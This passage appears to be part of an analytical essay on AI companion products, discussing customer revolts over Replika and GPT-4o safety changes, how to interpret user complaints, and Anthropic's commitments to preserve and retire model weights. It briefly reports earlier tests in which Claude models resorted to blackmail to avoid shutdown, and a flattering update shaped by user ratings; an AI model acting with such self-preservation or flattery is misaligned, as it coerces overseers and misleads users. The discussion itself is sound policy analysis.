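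The argument works well for dangers that anyone could have foreseen. Companies could have predicted without an experiment that children would use a free character app, or that some lonely users would mention suicide. Companies that left these problems until after release can't fairly cite their users' attachment as a reason not to correct them. For faults nobody could have predicted, a company does better to keep the tests and earlier versions it would need to correct them carefully.

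### What a customer revolt can and cannot show

After users protested, Luka restored erotic roleplay to earlier Replika customers, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying ones. A pessimistic interpretation is that a company can't make a companion safer if its customers love the unsafe version. Luka restored the feature without announcing a solution to the safety problem its chief executive had cited, and OpenAI resumed selling a model that did worse than its successor on emotional reliance. Subscribers have the most influence over a company's income, and the most dependent users have the strongest reason to subscribe, so the pressure to reverse a safety change may well come from the people it is meant to protect.

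But neither case clearly shows a market blocking a safety correction. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o as a product decision. Luka's safety problem concerned children, while most of the customers who revolted were adults. Both companies also limited their restorations to some customers, and GPT-4o's was temporary, so the revolts delayed or narrowed the changes but didn't stop them.

Research on side effects makes it quite plausible that users catch mistakes that tests miss. Tang and colleagues found changes that did not show up in measurements of the target trait or in a knowledge test, and people who talk to the same persona every day try it in far more situations than any benchmark covers. For example, OpenAI's flattering update did well in automated tests, but its fault became obvious within days of public use.

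That update is also the best evidence against relying on users' verdicts, because users' ratings helped produce it. People notice when a persona changes, but whether they like the change is poor evidence of whether it is good for them. They also can't see harm to others. An adult who misses erotic roleplay, for example, can't know how many 13-year-olds were using it.

Companies could learn more from a user backlash by separating complaints about the behaviour they meant to change from complaints about everything else. Suppose a company has trained a persona to stop encouraging a user's resentment of their family. If users complain that it no longer agrees with them about their mother, the training has worked, and the company should keep the change. If they complain that it has stopped making jokes or asking about their exams, the training has probably spread too far, and the company should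 repair it without restoring the old behaviour. Luka and OpenAI restored the old feature or model as a whole, which satisfied both kinds of complaint but made it harder to tell which had been justified.

### Keeping a retired model

If retraining a deployed model makes it worse, the developer needs the old weights to undo the change. On 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to write a report on each model it retires and to interview the model about its retirement. *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes the company's account of a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6. In that account, the model was generally neutral about being retired, but its requests included more support for users who had come to value a particular model's character.

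Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the drawbacks of retirement as losses for users who value a model, limits on research, and possible risks to safety and to the models' welfare. The safety concern has some basis in earlier tests, where Claude models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company made an exception for Opus 3 by keeping it available to paying users, partly because of demand, and gave it a weekly newsletter for its essays.

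A company that stores a model's original weights could compare a corrected persona with the original years later, or restore the original if the correction proved harmful. Storing them is also cheap. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's commitment as going beyond anything other labs had done.

Stored weights, however, are of no use to someone attached to a retired model. Mowshowitz also made this criticism and asked for practical ways to preserve some access. Anthropic's objection is the cost. Häggström's *On model weight preservation* quotes the company as saying that this grows roughly in line with the number of models it keeps available. Ten old models would therefore cost about ten times as much to offer as one, however few people used each. Anthropic made an exception for Opus 3, but users can't know whether their own favourite will be next.

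The promise also lasts only as long as the company. That may be a long time for Anthropic, but companion services are often small and short-lived, and even Character.AI went bankrupt within five years of its founding. A smaller company could deposit its weights with an outside body that would outlive it. The company would then have to decide who could request them, since the stored version would still have any behaviour that the company had retrained the model to stop.
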